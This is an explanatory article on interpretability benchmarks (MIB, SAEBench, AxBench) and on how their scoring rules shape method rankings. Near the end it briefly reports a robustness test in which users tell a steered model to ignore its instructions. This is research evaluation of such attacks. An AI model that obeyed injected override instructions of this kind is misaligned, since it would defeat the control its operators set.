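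### Carrying the one

In the variable track, the organisers write a small algorithm for each task, and entrants look for its variables inside the model. For addition, the variable to find is the carry. The algorithm adds the ones digits, carries a one if their sum reaches ten, and then adds the tens digits and the carry.

For example, the original prompt might be 17 + 25 and the counterfactual 30 + 47. Only the first sum needs a carry, since 7 + 5 is 12. Running the algorithm on 17 + 25 with the carry value from 30 + 47 gives 32 instead of 42. An entry passes this example if the corresponding swap inside the language model makes it answer 32 as well. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of examples in which the model and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap.

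To make the swap, the evaluation code takes the model's activation vector h at a chosen layer and token, and the vector h_c from the same place in the counterfactual run. It applies the entrant's featurizer F to both, copies the features that supposedly hold the carry from the second to the first, and converts the result back:

h′ = F⁻¹(F(h), with the chosen features taken from F(h_c))

The model then continues from h′. An entry therefore needs a featurizer, its inverse, a list of features and a script specifying which tokens to change.

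DAS meets the requirement for an inverse because it rotates the vector and can rotate it back exactly. MIB also accepts SAEs, but an SAE reconstructs the vector only approximately, so an entrant who uses one has to deal with the remainder, for instance by adding it back unchanged. A probe, which is a classifier trained to read a concept from activations, cannot enter on its own because it cannot write a changed value back.

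Choosing the token in advance favours researchers who already know a task well. In the addition prompt, the carry might be present at the second number, at the end of the prompt, or at both. A method that finds the right features will fail if it is applied to the wrong token. MIB does allow the position to vary between examples if the entrant supplies code that finds it.

The format also treats layers one at a time. For each layer, an entrant can supply a vector, a featurizer and a set of features, which the organisers score before reporting the average and best scores across layers. Developers of a method that represents the carry jointly across layers 10 to 15 would have to split it into six single-layer answers, each of which might be weak.

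The most consequential rule may be that the organisers choose beforehand which algorithm to look for in the model. For addition, that algorithm includes a carry, so DAS can train directly on examples where the carry differs. A method that discovers, without labels, that the model adds numbers in some other way gets no credit, because the leaderboard has no column for it. The rule also makes low scores hard to interpret. No baseline scores above 44% for the carry in Gemma-2 at any layer, while several exceed 95% at their best layer for the answer to a multiple-choice question. The featurizers might be missing the carry, or Gemma-2 might not compute one.

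The circuit track limits circuit size, but the variable track does not limit the number of features or the complexity of the featurizer. Copying the entire vector is a valid entry. It isolates nothing, yet at its best layer it scores 100% for the multiple-choice answer in Gemma-2, compared with 97% for DAS. It does much worse on RAVEL, where it changes a city's continent and language along with its country. Failure to isolate a variable is harder to detect when the featurizer is highly flexible. Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear featurizer can find almost any variable, even one that the model does not contain, and call for more controls. The rules allow non-linear featurizers as long as they have an inverse.

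Small test sets make scores noisier. If a method's true success rate on MCQA is 80%, its score on 50 questions has a standard error of nearly six percentage points, although averaging over layers may reduce this somewhat. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would be just over one point.

### Why there are two tracks

Mueller and colleagues explain that most existing methods either locate the important parts of a model or translate its activations into more meaningful features, so the benchmark has a track for each function. Separate tracks are useful because circuit methods and featurizers produce different kinds of output, and no obvious formula would rank an edge list against a rotation matrix. They also let a specialist in one problem compete without solving the other.

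The drawback of separate tracks is that finding a circuit and separating its signals can be a joint problem. For example, the heads that suppress attention to "John" carry both the name and its earlier position. A full explanation of the task must separate these signals and show which heads write and read them. In the circuit track, including these heads captures both signals together, and entrants get no credit for separating them. Entrants can separate the signals in the variable track, but they get no credit there for showing which heads write or read them.

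Some methods attempt both, for example by training SAEs throughout a model and then tracing a circuit from feature to feature. To enter MIB, their developers would have to split the result. They could submit the features to the variable track, one layer at a time, and a coarser circuit of whole components to the circuit track. Neither track would score the connections between features, which are these methods' distinctive result.

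A research group choosing between a specialised method and a combined one can expect full credit in the MIB table only for the specialised method. This doesn't mean that MIB discourages combined methods overall, since researchers can publish them elsewhere, and Arora and colleagues' extension shows that others can adapt the scoring.

### Entries, averages and the leaderboard in 2026

The organisers score entries on private test data and accept up to two submissions a week, not counting files that fail the format check. That allowed about two dozen attempts between the contest's call in May 2025 and its August deadline. The leaderboard has stayed open since, which allows about a hundred attempts a year. The weekly limit slows overfitting from repeated entries but does not cap the total number of submissions.

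Entrants may also skip some models and tasks, as long as they include at least two models. This helps groups with little computing power, but it makes averages hard to compare. For example, with Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, EAP-IG has an average CPR of 2.0 on IOI and MCQA but 1.3 on MCQA and the easy ARC questions.

For its overall ranking, the leaderboard passes each score through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and averages the results. The sigmoid limits how much one very high score can help, which favours consistent methods. Suppose method A has CPRs of 3.2 and 0.3 on two tasks, and method B has 1.6 on both. A wins on a plain average, by 1.75 to 1.60, but B wins with a standard sigmoid, by 0.83 to 0.77. When a reader filters the table, the leaderboard recalculates the average from the remaining scores, so two readers can see different methods in first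 place.

By September 2026, MAttr was first in the circuit track. Arora and colleagues report an average of 5.6 for MAttr and 1.95 for the runner-up. These must be plain averages, because a sigmoid never goes above 1. MAttr beat the runner-up by at least 45.9% on every combination of model and task, so no filter would have put the runner-up ahead on CPR.

Changing the metric can do what filtering cannot. On MIB's public test data, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that their own method, JuntaLearner, beat MAttr's released circuits on CMD, kill and net. They attribute a good part of MAttr's faithfulness on IOI with GPT-2 to overshooting. With the weights in the table above, an average CPR of 5.6 requires the nine submitted circuits to average about 7 in faithfulness.

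Researchers can also choose which part of the benchmark to report in their own papers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives only CMD scores, and only for Llama-3.1, where its method came first on three tasks and second on the other two. This is a legitimate use of MIB, but the results aren't comparable with first place on CPR across all four models.

The organisers have continued to edit the leaderboard's code since its launch. The file history on the project's Hugging Face account, mib-bench, includes a fix for ARC submissions and a correction to inconsistent variable names in the algorithms for IOI and RAVEL. For 2026, BlackboxNLP (2026) announced a Reproducibility Challenge, in which participants test published results against stronger baselines, including random ones, and on new datasets. Researchers get some credit for this checking, which they would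 not get from a ranking by score.

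## Rankings recomputed: single-layer and multi-layer comparisons

MIB's variable track gives each method two scores, its average over all of a model's layers and its score at its best layer. Both come from the same experiments, so anyone can rank the methods by each score and see how much the order changes. Averaging favours a method that works fairly well at every layer over one that works perfectly at some layers and badly at others, and best-layer scoring does the reverse.

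### First by one rule, third by the other

The clearest case is the multiple-choice task on Gemma-2. The organisers' algorithm for "A box is brown. What color is a box?" first finds the position of the right option in the list, say fourth, and then looks up the letter at that position, D. Position and letter are separate variables, each with its own score.

Mueller and colleagues tested five baselines. DAS learns its own directions, and the full vector simply swaps everything at the chosen layer and token. The other three learn a mask, meaning a choice of which features to swap. One picks from the raw dimensions of the activation vector, another from its principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), and the third from the features of an SAE. These are their scores on Gemma-2, in percent:

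| Method | Letter, average | Letter, best layer | Position, average | Position, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95 | 97 | 77 | 93 |
| Mask on raw dimensions | 84 | 99 | 63 | 84 |
| Mask on SAE features | 73 | 90 | 51 | 65 |
| Full vector | 61 | 100 | 44 | 77 |
| Mask on principal components | 57 | 96 | 52 | 81 |

For the letter, DAS leads by 11 points on average but comes third at the best layer, where the full vector rises from fourth to first and the SAE falls from third to last. For the position, DAS comes first and the mask on raw dimensions second, both on average and at the best layer.

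### What the whole vector carries

The full vector's perfect score looks less impressive once one works through the test. Suppose the original prompt labels its options A to D and lists brown fourth, so the answer is D. MIB pairs it with three kinds of counterfactual prompt, in which the right option moves, the letters change, or both. After a swap, the correct output depends on which variable the researcher was trying to change:

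| Counterfactual prompt | Correct output for the letter | Correct output for the position |
|---|---|---|
| Brown second, letters A to D | B | B |
| Brown fourth, letters Q to T | T | D |
| Brown second, letters Q to T | R | B |

Near the end of the model, the vector at the last token already holds the letter the model is about to output. Swapping the full vector there makes the model give the counterfactual prompt's own answer (B, T or R), which is correct for the letter in every row but correct for the position only in the first row. If the three rows count equally, this swap scores 100% on the letter and 33% on the position without separating the letter from the position.

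At a middle layer, the same vector may hold the position but not yet the letter. The swap then produces B, D and B, which scores 100% for the position and 33% for the letter. In very early layers, the vector at the last token holds neither, so the model still answers D. The scores are then 33% for the position and 0% for the letter.

The real experiments are more complicated than this, partly because Mueller and colleagues tried two tokens at each layer, the last token and the letter of the correct option, and kept whichever scored higher. They attribute the full vector's low average to both variables occupying the same features.

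Choosing the right layer can therefore achieve much of what a featurizer does. In Qwen-2.5, the smallest model in this column, the full vector scores 99 for the position at its best layer, against 100 for DAS. At some layer, the model apparently represents the position but not yet the letter, so a researcher who finds that layer hardly needs a featurizer. In Gemma-2, the full vector scores only 77 at its best layer, 16 points below DAS. The variables probably overlap more in that model, and DAS scores higher because it can separate them.

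The best-layer score suits a researcher who wants to know whether a variable is present anywhere in the model, while the average suits one who wants a featurizer they can use without knowing which layer to look at. But the average includes layers where the model may not have computed the variable yet, and an accurate method should score low at those layers. A method that found the variable at four layers and correctly found nothing at the other 22 would have a very low average.

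Swapping the full vector is also a special case of DAS, in which DAS uses as many directions as the vector has dimensions. With that many directions, DAS could match the 100%. Since the track sets no limit on features, a developer who cared only about the best-layer column for the letter would have reason to do this, even though DAS would no longer isolate the part of the vector that encodes the letter.

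### The other columns

The gap between 97 and 100 on Gemma-2 is one or two questions on a test set of 50, so on its own it might be noise. The easy ARC questions are a better check because their test set has 1,188 questions and MIB uses the same two-step algorithm for them. On Gemma-2, DAS again beats the full vector for the letter on average, 88 to 63, and again loses to it at the best layer, 94 to 100. Six points is about 70 questions, or somewhat fewer after the organisers drop those the model gets wrong, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

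The published tables allow the same comparison in 18 columns, each a combination of task, model and variable. IOI is excluded because MIB scores it differently. When scores are averaged across layers, DAS leads the baselines in all 18 columns. When each method is ranked by its best layer, DAS leads alone in 12, ties for first in two and loses in four. All four losses are for the letter variable, and the full vector comes first or ties for first in all five letter columns. DAS leads under both rules in the six RAVEL columns, where full-vector swaps do badly.

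Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also rank differently under the two rules. In all eight multiple-choice columns with an SAE score, including ARC, the SAE has a higher average score than the full vector but a lower best-layer score. For the position in Gemma-2, for instance, the SAE averages 51 and the full vector 44, while their best-layer scores are 65 and 77.

Another finding about SAEs depends much less on whether scores are averaged across layers or taken from the best layer. On MIB's website, Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are generally no better than the raw dimensions of the vector. By average, the mask on SAE features beats the mask on raw dimensions in none of the 16 columns that include both. By best layer, it wins in two, by one point each. Researchers who stopped using SAEs for this purpose because of MIB would not have been relying on the choice between average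 and best layer.

Published scores can also change between versions. For the carry in Gemma-2, the contest report by Arad and colleagues gives DAS an average of 31 and a best layer of 35, which puts it fourth of the five baselines on average and joint last at the best layer. The conference version of Mueller and colleagues' paper gives 56 and 69, which puts it first by both rules. The 44% ceiling for baselines in that column therefore holds only in the contest report. The Llama-3.1 scores are identical in the two tables, so the most likely explanation is that someone reran the Gemma-2 experiments. The count of 18 columns above uses the conference version. With the contest report's table, DAS would lead by average in 17.

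### The luck in a best layer

Picking the highest of many noisy scores gives a number that is too high. Gemma-2 has 26 layers. Suppose a method's true accuracy is 80% at every one of them, the test has 50 questions, and errors at different layers are independent. At any one layer, the chance of getting at least 45 questions right is about 5%. The chance that at least one of the 26 layers does so is

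1 − (1 − 0.048)²⁶ ≈ 0.72

or 72%. The expected score at the best layer is about 90%, ten points above the truth, while the expected average over layers is still 80%.

The real inflation is almost certainly smaller. All layers are tested on the same 50 questions, and each layer changes the residual stream only modestly, so a question that a method gets wrong at layer 14 will probably also be wrong at layer 15. If the 26 layers behaved like five independent groups, the expected best score would be about 86%, and if every layer got the same questions wrong, it would be 80%. True accuracy also varies between layers, so fewer of them have a realistic chance of the top score. On easy ARC, which has 1,188 questions, even fully independent errors would raise the best score only to about 82%.

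How much this matters for MIB depends on which data the organisers used to choose the layer. Mueller and colleagues describe fitting features on training data, evaluating them, taking the highest-scoring token at each layer, and reporting the best layer's score and the average across layers. They mention no separate data for choosing the token or the layer, so the best-layer figures appear to be the maximum of the evaluation scores. Choosing the best token would also inflate the average slightly. With two equally good tokens per layer and the same assumptions as before, the expected average would be about 83% instead of 80%.

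Entrants could easily fix this by choosing the layer and token on the multiple-choice task's validation set, which has 50 questions, and reporting the score on the separate test set. The expected score in the example would then be 80%, whichever layer they chose.

Luck of this kind raises every method's score, so it changes ranks less than it changes scores. But a method with a true accuracy of 97% can gain at most three points, while one at 80% has much more room, so the best-layer column probably understates the gap between strong and mediocre methods. A method tested on a single layer chosen in advance gains nothing from this luck and may look worse than one tested on all 26.

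### Why a multi-layer method needs a budget

All of these scores come from changing one layer at a time, which can miss a variable spread over several layers. Suppose that attention heads at layer 10 copy the carry to the end of an addition prompt, and heads at layer 20 copy it there again from the second number. A researcher who swaps the carry at layer 15 changes the first copy, but layer 20 then restores the original value. By layer 22 the model may already have added the carry to the tens digits, leaving no separate variable to swap. Swapping at layers 10 and 20 together would succeed, but every single-layer method would score badly, and a table of such methods would suggest that the model doesn't represent the carry.

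According to *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), a study of how language models process instructions, testing one component at a time can undervalue a component whose influence depends on another elsewhere in the model, because the test records little effect whenever that other component is inactive.

The simplest multi-layer intervention swaps activations at several layers in one run. The researcher stores the activations from the counterfactual prompt, then runs the original prompt and replaces the chosen activations with the stored ones as the computation reaches them. The model recalculates everything in between from the altered values.

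Other methods learn features that span layers. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024, as an extension of the SAE. An SAE reads one layer and rebuilds that layer, while a crosscoder reads several layers and rebuilds all of them from one shared set of features. If aˡ is the activation vector at layer l, the features are

f = ReLU(Σₗ Eˡaˡ + b)

and the reconstruction of each layer is Dˡf plus a constant. E and D are learned matrices, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A concept that persists from layer 10 to layer 15 can then be one feature, where six separate SAEs might list it six times.

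Each layer of the model has attention heads and an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. A cross-layer transcoder imitates the MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and all later ones. A researcher can therefore link a feature directly to its effect in a much later layer, without tracing it through every layer between.

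Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders don't fit MIB's variable track without modification, because the track requires a single-layer featurizer with an inverse. A crosscoder computes its features from the vectors of several layers. A cross-layer transcoder has no such inverse because it predicts MLP outputs rather than reconstructing its input.

Opening the track to multi-layer methods would create a different problem. Let M(S) be the best score that any method could reach by changing at most S layers. Every single-layer intervention is also allowed when S is 2, so

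M(1) ≤ M(2) ≤ M(3) ≤ …

In a merged table with no limit on S, changing more layers would do little to hurt a method's ranking and would often improve it, even if the extra layers explained nothing.

Selection luck would also increase. With 26 layers, there are 2,951 ways to choose up to three of them. If each choice gave an intervention with a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, and a developer tried them all on the 50 questions from the earlier example, the expected best score would be about 97%. Overlapping sets of layers would make similar errors, so the actual best score would be far lower, but multi-layer entries would still have an unfair advantage unless developers chose their layers using separate data.

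A merged ranking needs a budget, and the choice of budget can favour one method over another. The full-vector method acts on one layer and needs no training and almost no compute, but it changes all 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2's vector. DAS may change only a few directions, but it has to train them. A crosscoder over 26 layers has as many parameters as 26 SAEs of the same width but only a 26th as many features, so it would look much smaller than the SAEs if the organisers counted features instead of parameters. A cross-layer transcoder would look large by parameter count, because it needs 351 output matrices for 26 layers, while a separate transcoder for each layer would need a total of 26.

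Separate rankings avoid this choice but leave the question from the carry example open. If single-layer methods score 40% in their table and multi-layer methods score 90% in theirs, the variable may be spread across layers, or the multi-layer methods may have had more freedom to fit the test. To distinguish these explanations, organisers would have to run the same method with one layer, then two, then more, and publish every score. If the score on fresh data rose steeply from one layer to two and then levelled off, that would be good evidence that the variable is spread across two layers.

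MIB already has one column, IOI, where multi-layer answers are normal. The baselines there work on the outputs of the four attention heads in GPT-2 that suppress attention to the repeated name, two in layer 7 and two in layer 8. Mueller and colleagues searched for the best assignment of whole heads to variables. They assigned the position of the repeated name to both layer 7 heads and one layer 8 head, and its identity to the other layer 8 head.

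The score in this column is a squared error, so lower is better. DAS scores 2.20 for the position and 2.08 for the identity, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for whole heads. DAS therefore still leads in a setting with two layers, although it beats the mask on raw dimensions by only 0.02 for the position. Mueller and colleagues chose the heads using a circuit from earlier work by Wang and colleagues. They ran no IOI baselines in this track for the other three models and left future entrants to find the heads.

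### Components chosen alone and together

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on budgets in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*. They look for the set of at most S components with the largest joint effect on a model's behaviour. When S is 1, this is the usual single-component test.

One of their behaviours is gender bias. Given the prompt "The technician told the customer that she", a model may prefer the continuation "could pay with cash", which implies that the customer is the woman, over "had completed the repair", which implies that the technician is. The counterfactual prompt replaces "she" with "he". Yan and colleagues copy the activations of chosen attention heads from the counterfactual prompt into the original and measure the relative change in the ratio between the two continuations' probabilities. A score of 0.45 means that the less stereotypical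 continuation became 45% more likely relative to the other.

The simplest way to choose heads is to test each one alone and keep the top scorers. A greedy search instead adds one head at a time, each time picking the one that helps most given those already chosen. The method that Yan and colleagues propose considers all heads at once. Each has a dial m between 0 (leave it alone) and 1 (replace it), and gradient descent adjusts all the dials together to increase the effect, subject to the penalty

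λ₁ Σ m + λ₂ Σ m(1 − m)

The first term pushes dials towards zero. The second is largest at 0.5, so it pushes them towards one end or the other. The penalties grow during the search, which stops when no more than S dials are above 0.5.

This joint search beat the one-at-a-time method in 55 of 56 comparisons across seven models, two datasets and four budgets. The exception is on Llama-3.2-1B, where the winner changes with the budget. The random column gives the best of 1,000 random sets:

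| Heads replaced | Random | One at a time | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.326 | 0.450 | 0.366 |
| 20% | 0.383 | 0.416 | 0.444 |
| 30% | 0.387 | 0.400 | 0.477 |
| 40% | 0.418 | 0.366 | 2.449 |

The one-at-a-time method gets worse as it adds heads, and by 40% it does worse than the random sets. Each head helps by itself, but together they interfere, which single-component scores can't reveal. At 10%, the joint search missed a better set that a cruder method found. The inequality for M(S) describes the best possible set, which a real search may not find.

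Even the winner at 20% depends on whether the budget is a maximum or an exact requirement. If it is a maximum, the set of 10% that scored 0.450 also qualifies and beats the joint search's 0.444. Otherwise, the joint search wins. At 30%, the joint search leads under either rule. The score of 2.449 at 40% is hard to interpret, because the measure has no upper limit and replacing that many heads may disrupt much else in the model.

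Compute also matters when comparing methods. On GPT-2 medium with a 10% budget, the greedy search scored 0.208, the joint search 0.203 and the one-at-a-time method 0.191. The greedy search took almost six hours (for all its budgets up to 40%), the joint search about a minute and a half, and the one-at-a-time method nearly three minutes. A table sorted by score alone would put the greedy search first, though few researchers would wait almost six hours for a gain of 0.005 over the joint search.

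Yan and colleagues also ran into the problem of merging categories when they put GPT-2 medium's 384 attention heads and 24,576 MLP neurons in one pool with one budget. The search selected neurons almost exclusively, because they far outnumber the heads and have a stronger combined effect. Attention heads appeared in the results only after Yan and colleagues treated all the neurons in a layer as a single component.

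With that change, they searched LLaMA-13B for the ten components that mattered most for tracking variables in equations. They found eight heads and two MLP blocks, spread over nine of the model's 40 layers. A single-layer method could have captured at most two of the ten.

These results support testing components together, but they don't compare single-layer with multi-layer methods directly, since every method in the table could choose heads from any layer. Methods also score well by having a large effect on the output, which is easier than isolating a variable. A set of heads that greatly changes gender bias may also change many other things.

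### The circuit track's answer

MIB's circuit track is in effect a merged ranking of multi-layer explanations, with a limit on the share of the model's edges that a circuit may keep. The advantage of judging components together is less clear there. Mueller and colleagues note that UGS, a mask-learning method that considers many edges at once, is not the top performer.

Exact edge patching, which tests edges one by one, has mixed results. On IOI, it scores 2.30 on CPR with GPT-2, against 1.85 for the gradient-based baseline EAP-IG, but with Qwen-2.5 it scores 1.21 against 1.63. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many change at once.

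The budget also leaves open how to summarise results across circuit sizes. CPR rewards strong performance, while CMD rewards close resemblance to the full model, so the two can favour different methods. On the multiple-choice task with Llama-3.1, the node-level baseline NAP-IG has the highest CPR, at 1.87, compared with 1.00 for plain edge attribution patching. On CMD, where lower is better, Mueller and colleagues give NAP-IG 0.33, which is much better than a random circuit's 0.74 but more than three times the 0.09 for plain edge attribution patching.

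The disagreement extends to other columns. Four edge-level baselines have scores in all eleven columns of both tables in Arad and colleagues' report. Of these four, EAP-IG ranks first or joint first in ten columns on CPR but only six on CMD. Some of its losses on CMD are by 0.01, which may not be meaningful, but on the harder ARC questions it falls from first on CPR to third on CMD. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the metric.

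## Benchmarks for one family of methods and benchmarks open to all

MIB puts sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the same table as supervised methods. Before 2025, researchers who built SAEs mostly compared them with other SAEs, using two numbers. One is sparsity, the number of features active at once. The other is fidelity, or how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. A common measure of fidelity is

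loss recovered = (H₀ − H_SAE) / (H₀ − H)

where H is the model's usual prediction error, H₀ is its error with the activations set to zero, and H_SAE is its error with the reconstruction. If these are 2.0, 12.0 and 2.5, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy guided most new SAE designs. Both are easy to calculate without labels, but neither shows that a feature means anything. In theory, an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly, using one feature at a time, without explaining anything.

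### Choosing between sparse autoencoders

Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. They trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 65,000 features on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and of a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, and scored them on eight measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well from the reconstruction |
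| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features can identify a known concept, such as a profession |
| Absorption | Whether a feature misses some cases of its concept because other features cover them |
| RAVEL | Whether one can change a city's country without changing its language |
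| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous biology knowledge and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting gender features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one class's features leaves the other classes intact |

One design, the Matryoshka SAE, nests small sets of features inside larger ones so that it learns both general and specific concepts. (It is a different method from Matryoshka Attribution, which finds circuits.) It ranks fifth of the seven designs on the old trade-off when fewer than 100 features are active, but it is the best on five of the eight measures, at least in the usual range of sparsity.

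In absorption, one of the five, a feature for words that start with S may respond to 95% of them and ignore an arbitrary 5%, because a more specific feature responds to those instead. Ordinary SAE training encourages such gaps, since one active feature is sparser than two. As Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of features, most designs got worse at isolating concepts, while the Matryoshka SAE generally improved. Anyone who looked only at sparsity and fidelity would have passed over the Matryoshka SAE. Both rankings include the same seven designs, so the reversal comes from the new tests and not from a change of category.

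Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the eight measures into one score, because users want different things from an SAE and any weights would be arbitrary. An average would also hide useful exceptions. The ReLU SAE, the original design, does worse than the others on five measures but is best at identifying a concept from a single feature when more than 200 features are active.

An SAE-only benchmark suits a researcher who has already decided to use an SAE and needs to choose a design and a level of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same data in the same order, so differences in score mostly reflect the design. Such control is hard to achieve when the entries are as different as a prompt and a rotation matrix. The choice of language model still matters, since the Matryoshka SAE's advantage at removing spurious correlations doesn't appear in Pythia-160M.

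Researchers can't learn from an SAE-only ranking whether to use an SAE at all. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks, but they kept those tasks to cover a wide range of uses. SAEs do better on others, such as automated interpretability, where SAE features score well above individual neurons, principal components and the raw dimensions of the residual stream.

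### Prompts and features in one table

Stanford NLP's *AxBench* (2025) compares SAEs with very different methods on two tasks. In concept detection, a method has to detect from a model's activations whether a text contains a given concept. In activation steering, it has to change the activations so that the model's answer includes the concept. For example, if the concept is "terms related to apple trees" and the user asks for a poem, the model should write one that includes apple trees.

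For each concept, the evaluation uses ten instructions, five to choose how strongly to steer and five to score the result. A language model judges each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and is fluent (f). The score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent poem without apple trees therefore scores 0, and one with marks of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5.

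In the simplest entry, prompting, another language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the evaluation code places it before the user's request. Difference-in-means takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds a multiple of the result to the model's activations. ReFT-r1, which AxBench introduced, learns a direction from labelled examples. The SAE entry amplifies the feature whose label matches the concept.

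Prompting scores 0.894 for steering, ReFT-r1 0.543, difference-in-means 0.239 and the SAE 0.165, averaged over two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models. Difference-in-means is nevertheless among the best methods for detecting concepts, so a method can be good at detection without being good at steering. SAEs are not competitive at either task.

If AxBench had accepted only SAEs, its steering table would have had two entries at launch, with average scores of 0.165 and 0.157, and the higher would have ranked first. Because AxBench also accepted other methods, readers could see that a written instruction scored more than five times as high.

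Prompting is a demanding baseline, though. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison can seem unfair, since developers train such models to follow instructions. A prompt also reveals nothing about the model's internals. Prompting's score should matter to someone who just wants apple trees in a poem, but difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 are more relevant comparisons for someone who wants to know how the model represents apple trees.

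### One vector at one layer

The public leaderboard on AxBench's project page covers only steering, and its title limits it to "rank-1" methods. A rank-1 method changes activations along a single direction, replacing the activation vector h with h + αw, where the vector w gives the direction and α sets the strength. Each column is for one model and one layer. Researchers submit a method by proposing a change to the page, and Stanford NLP lists no other conditions.

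In November 2025 the leaderboard had eleven rows, three of them added since the original experiments. RePS, a new way to train the vector, comes from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). HyperSteer, from *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025), is a network that generates the vector. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used ordinary SAE features but filtered out those unlikely to work. These are seven of the rows:

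| Method | Listed average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer | 0.917 | – | 0.742 | 1.091 | – |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| RePS | 0.720 | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE, filtered | 0.508 | – | – | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
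| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting doesn't act on any layer, but its score still varies between columns because each column has its own list of concepts.

The rank limit makes entries easy to compare with an SAE feature, which is also one direction at one layer. It excludes LoReFT and LoRA, two kinds of lightweight fine-tuning that AxBench applied to four layers at once. LoReFT averaged 0.741 in those experiments, so without the limit it would have come third, ahead of RePS.

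More layers and directions don't always help. Wu and colleagues trained all three kinds of intervention with their RePS objective, using rank 4 and four layers for LoRA and LoReFT:

| Intervention | 2B, list 10 | 2B, list 20 | 9B, list 20 | 9B, list 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
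| LoReFT | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

A multi-layer method comes first in three of the leaderboard's four columns, but the single vector wins easily on the two larger Gemma-3 models. The extra layers help only if training finds good settings for them, and Wu and colleagues say that a more exhaustive search might have improved LoRA and LoReFT. A separate category for rank-1 methods therefore protects them from some rivals on small models, but they may not need that protection on large ones.

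### What researchers built on AxBench

RePS trains its vector on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training makes the answer with the concept more likely than the other when the vector is added, and less likely when the vector's direction is removed. AxBench's data lacked such pairs, so Wu and colleagues generated the missing answers. They also searched for good settings, using 72 runs for each combination of objective and intervention on the Gemma-2 models.

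That search may explain much of the improvement. Wu and colleagues applied the same tuning to a vector trained with a conventional objective, and it averaged 0.650, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1 and 0.720 for RePS. About three fifths of the gain over ReFT-r1 therefore appeared without the new objective. The comparison is rough because AxBench's developers designed ReFT-r1 for detection as well as steering.

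HyperSteer reads a written description of a concept and outputs a vector for it. Sun and colleagues trained it on all of AxBench's roughly 16,000 concept descriptions. Its listed average is 0.917 over two columns, compared with 0.894 over four for prompting. On the two columns they share, prompting averages 0.903, which reduces HyperSteer's lead from 0.023 to about 0.013. HyperSteer had also trained on the concepts used in this comparison. On concepts it had never seen, it scored 0.608 with the smaller model and 0.934 with the larger, against 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. These HyperSteer scores are still higher than ReFT-r1's scores on concepts ReFT-r1 had trained on.

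HyperSteer is also a borderline case of "rank-1". It adds one vector at one layer, as the leaderboard's title requires, but it computes that vector with a trainable copy of Gemma-2 that has the later layers removed. This network takes as input both the concept description and the model's activations on the user's request, so the vector can point in a different direction for every request. A simpler version uses only the description and gives each concept one fixed vector. It scores 0.512 and 0.751, below RePS in both columns. If the leaderboard required a fixed vector for each concept, HyperSteer would rank below both prompting and RePS.

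RePS and HyperSteer both used AxBench's data and scoring. Their main experiments cover steering, the task with a public ranking, and leave out detection, which has none. Incentive theory predicts this choice, but Zhengxuan Wu, who led the work on AxBench, also led the RePS paper and co-authored HyperSteer, so the two projects are weak evidence of how other researchers respond to the benchmark.

Wu and colleagues went beyond the leaderboard's task by testing whether a vector could keep a concept out of a model's answers, and whether it would still work when users told the model to ignore its instructions. On Gemma-3-27B under this attack, the RePS vector scored 0.734, and prompting, which placed an instruction before the user's message, scored 0.275. Without the attack and on a different set of concepts, prompting was better, 1.258 to 1.031. Prompting's lead over steering therefore depends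 on the task, and researchers needed new data to learn this.

### Better features or fewer concepts

Better evidence of AxBench's influence comes from researchers at other universities who responded to it. Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs did badly partly because the benchmark used the wrong features. Researchers usually label a feature by the texts that activate it, but a feature can respond to a concept without making the model write about it. When they strongly amplified a feature that responds to the word "primary", the model repeated the word "school", whereas amplifying a feature for hair produced coherent sentences about hair.

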